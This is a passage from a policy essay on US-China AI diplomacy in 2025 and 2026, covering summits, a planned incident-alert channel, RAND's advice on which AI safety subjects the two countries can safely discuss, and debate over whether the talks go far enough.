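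Xi nevertheless kept supporting open-source AI, even though nobody can recall a powerful open model once people have downloaded it. Kendra Schaefer argues in the DigiChina collection that the worldwide popularity of Chinese open models gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Even a cautious Party would be reluctant to give up that chance if, as Blanchette describes, it holds on to whatever is currently working.

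The warnings about risk also fit Blanchette's description of the Party as cautious, but there are other explanations. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group told DigiChina that Chinese officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while those models lagged. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, Beijing has more reason to show other countries that it shares their concerns. Arcesati adds that "control" has meant several things in Chinese policy, including political control and a preference for domestic technology, so it's unclear how much Xi worries about AI systems pursuing their own goals.

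Rules that burden Chinese companies would be better evidence than speeches. Lu says Beijing still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models. Arcesati mentions media reports that Beijing may restrict access to Chinese open models, but even that might be an attempt to stop know-how from leaking abroad.

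## AI talks between Washington and Beijing

Beijing's agreements with the United States are another way to judge how seriously it takes the risks of AI. By December 2026 the two governments had promised to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but they had not agreed to limit how powerful their AI systems become.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first talks devoted to AI, but reached no agreement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, who was then Biden's national security adviser, describes this in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) as their first substantive joint statement on AI's national-security risks.

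The official talks resumed only after Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Before the trip, Treasury officials said the leaders would discuss cooperation on "security and threats from nonstate actors", according to Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* Afterward, China announced an AI dialogue but gave no date. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that Washington had issued no similar statement, but MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) said both governments had agreed to resume talks.

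Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed trade and AI in New York on September 20 (The Korea Times, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). Xi came to the White House four days later. According to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), the summit produced a communication channel and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November. It ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, so outsiders know the terms mostly from officials' descriptions.

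The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people, but here it seems to be a new name for AI in general. The new name is therefore poor evidence that Beijing has joined a race to AGI, and Chan and colleagues doubt that it has.

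In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the two governments would share methods for testing advanced models and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning.

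Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

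Bessent's version would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a general plan in advance, and his account comes from a television interview rather than an agreed text. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) makes a larger claim in its headline, but BigGo is a news aggregator and Xinhua's account is much vaguer, so the claim needs better evidence.

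It is unclear whether officials also held the November round of the AI dialogue as a separate meeting. Brookings scheduled an online event for November 23, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), on how the two countries were moving forward with the dialogue and the incident channel.

China is also pursuing AI diplomacy with other countries. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its suggested headquarters. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai a year later, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese commentators said those partnerships helped push Washington into AI talks, but they can't be the only reason, because two months earlier the Treasury was already planning to raise AI in Beijing.

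Trump has little interest in a worldwide body of this kind. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A two-country dialogue lets Washington talk to Beijing without joining an organization that Beijing designed.

### RAND's advice on what to discuss

The main difficulty in these talks is that helping China make its AI safer might also help make that AI more powerful. RAND's January 2025 commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* tries to separate the subjects that are fairly safe to discuss from those that are not.

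RAND's commentary draws on the history of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union because an accidental or rogue Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Experts on the two sides already knew each other, which made sharing easier. A lack of earlier contact hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. The commentary concludes that American and Chinese AI specialists should start meeting now, even if they have little to agree on yet.

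It advises more caution about technical safety research, partly because some methods work equally well for purposes Americans would dislike. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly, and the raters could reward loyalty to the Communist Party as easily as honesty. Similarly, a test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks contains tasks that a developer could use to train a model to attack.

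Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, carries a less obvious risk because its findings have occasionally inspired more efficient model designs. Such designs would help Chinese developers make up for their shortage of chips.

Even a purely defensive improvement could be harmful if it leads an army to trust its AI more and use it in more dangerous situations before it is reliable enough. American officials declined to share permissive action links with Pakistan partly because of a similar fear, that Pakistan would then keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness.

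RAND considers nontechnical subjects less risky. These include:

- frameworks for managing risk, including "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises particular precautions if a model shows a particular dangerous ability;
- "red lines", the points at which a model's abilities or behavior should cause greater concern;
- lessons from setting up and running a government AI safety institute; and
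- systems for reporting AI incidents.

The United States might learn something from China about incident reporting. At the time of the commentary, China had three regulations on AI systems, all of which required some kind of incident reporting. American policymakers were still discussing how a reporting system should work.

The distinction is sensible, though some of the examples are stronger than others. Researchers published the basic method of reinforcement learning from human feedback years ago, and Chinese developers already use it, so a general discussion of it would reveal very little. Unpublished tests and new interpretability findings are more sensitive. RAND's commentary acknowledges that skilled Chinese researchers would probably find most American technical secrets eventually, but says that even a few months' lead could matter, particularly if AI progress speeds up.

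One part of the commentary is now out of date. In January 2025, China had no official national counterpart to the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration has since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October 2025, China had a new AI safety body. Elmgren (2025), who has worked with RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that the body brought together leading experts but was struggling to turn its ambitions into influence. American officials now have a more obvious group to contact, though it may not be able to commit the Chinese government to anything.

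A RAND paper from May 2026 proposes possible ways to keep open the option of U.S.-China cooperation on AI. Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), a discussion page about the paper, summarizes its premise as "preserving strategic optionality", meaning that the United States benefits from being able to cooperate with China later, even if it doesn't want to now. This contingency planning doesn't depend on believing that Beijing is trustworthy today.

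Neither the 2025 commentary nor that summary names a RAND center, so the proposals are not necessarily the position of Blanchette's group. The same caution applies to a paper that RAND promoted in its *Policy Currents* newsletter, on how the two countries could avoid an unwanted war over AGI. The paper says cooperation will require "a deliberate and carefully calibrated diplomatic effort", and that laying the groundwork is urgent.

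### An example: keeping a dangerous model from criminals

Suppose a Chinese company is about to release an open-weight model, and its testers find that the model can guide an amateur through a serious cyberattack on a hospital. A criminal in Ohio could download the model the day it was released. Both governments would want to know about the danger before then.

If the alert channel worked as Bessent described, Beijing could tell Washington that a model had crossed a danger threshold, what kind of harm it could cause, and whether anyone outside the company that built it had a copy. Washington would have to give Beijing the same warning if thieves stole a similar model from an American laboratory. Each side would gain time to fix vulnerable systems, alert hospitals and look for people misusing the model. Such warnings are easier to agree on than limits on military AI because neither side benefits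 from criminals having the model.

Sharing the full test results would be much riskier. A developer could train on the test tasks, and a list of prompts that got past the model's safeguards would amount to instructions for misuse. Even a short warning shows a competitor that a company has a model with that ability, perhaps before the public knows. A report of a theft suggests a weakness in a laboratory's security, and a government that learned about a software flaw from a warning could exploit it before the other side fixed it.

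*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines the same dangers. Its many authors include Casey Mahoney, a political scientist at RAND. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues ask whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give someone an opportunity to do harm. They argue that the answer depends on the area of cooperation, so a general rule for or against working with China on AI safety would be too crude.

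For the hospital case, the two governments could agree in advance on thresholds and a short standard form for alerts, without sharing the tests themselves. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices could fit within those limits. Officials could compare, without revealing test questions, how long developers test a model and who can stop a release.

The weakness is that each government would have to take the other's word that a model had stayed below the threshold. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) study how the two countries might check that each is keeping its commitments. Better verification would allow more ambitious agreements, but a simple alert channel can be useful without it, because a true warning helps even if the other side sometimes stays silent.

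### Blanchette and bargaining with Beijing

Blanchette does not seem to have set out a position on the AI dialogue or on what Washington should offer Beijing in AI negotiations. His Foreign Affairs and Trivium China interviews took place before the three summits of 2026. His co-author Hass later discussed AI cooperation with Kyle Chan in the Brookings interview, but those are Hass and Chan's views.

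Blanchette's broader account of the Party suggests how Beijing might bargain, although this is an inference. A cautious leadership would probably welcome a dialogue that requires little of it and provides information about American AI, but it would be much less willing to let foreigners inspect Chinese laboratories. If Beijing is as set on self-reliance as he believes, an offer of better American chips would win few concessions.

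The May summit fits this last point. MLex noted that chip controls were not discussed, partly because Beijing felt less urgency about getting them eased. This is a problem for the strategy Salib (2026) proposes in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. Salib argues that Beijing will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries. That threat weakens as China needs American technology less, though it still has some force because China is short of advanced chips.

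Washington tightened its AI chip restrictions shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, as BigGo Finance reported, but Xi still called for coordination on AI safety. That suggests Beijing is willing to keep the safety talks separate from the chip dispute, at least while it wants a stable trade relationship. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new restrictions as a test of how long the improvement in relations can last. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved after the meeting.

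### Whether the talks achieved enough

The results of the September summit look modest compared with what some people in Washington wanted. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, had proposed five results beforehand, including an "AI red phone" for emergencies, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down, and a working group with a date to meet. The leaders agreed on something like the red phone and scheduled another round of talks, but announced no definition. Without a shared definition, one government might consider an incident an emergency while the other considers it an ordinary software problem.

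Trump's attitude is another reason for doubt. He said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that leaders' support isn't enough, and that the result is "a channel rather than a process" unless government agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up.

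Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. A government has a strong reason to race if it thinks its rival will secretly continue and gain a decisive advantage, even if both would be safer slowing down. Restraint makes more sense if racing is likely to end badly for the winner too, or if each side can catch the other cheating. Bessent said on September 8 that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause."

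People who favor a narrower approach would start with what is possible under that level of distrust. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) wanted the talks to build a common understanding of AI before anyone negotiated specific results. Kelly and colleagues similarly argue for regular talks before the first AI crisis. The history of permissive action links supports them to some extent, since it suggests that early contact between experts can help later. But the United States and the Soviet Union both understood nuclear weapons well, while AI is changing so quickly that officials could spend a year agreeing on a threshold that no longer means much.

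The narrow approach is probably the realistic one for now, because neither government has shown that it would accept a slowdown or the inspections needed to enforce it. But the two governments should still make the alert channel specific by naming the people who will answer a warning and defining a serious incident. Doing so would give away almost no technology, and RAND's January 2025 commentary described subjects of this kind as relatively safe.
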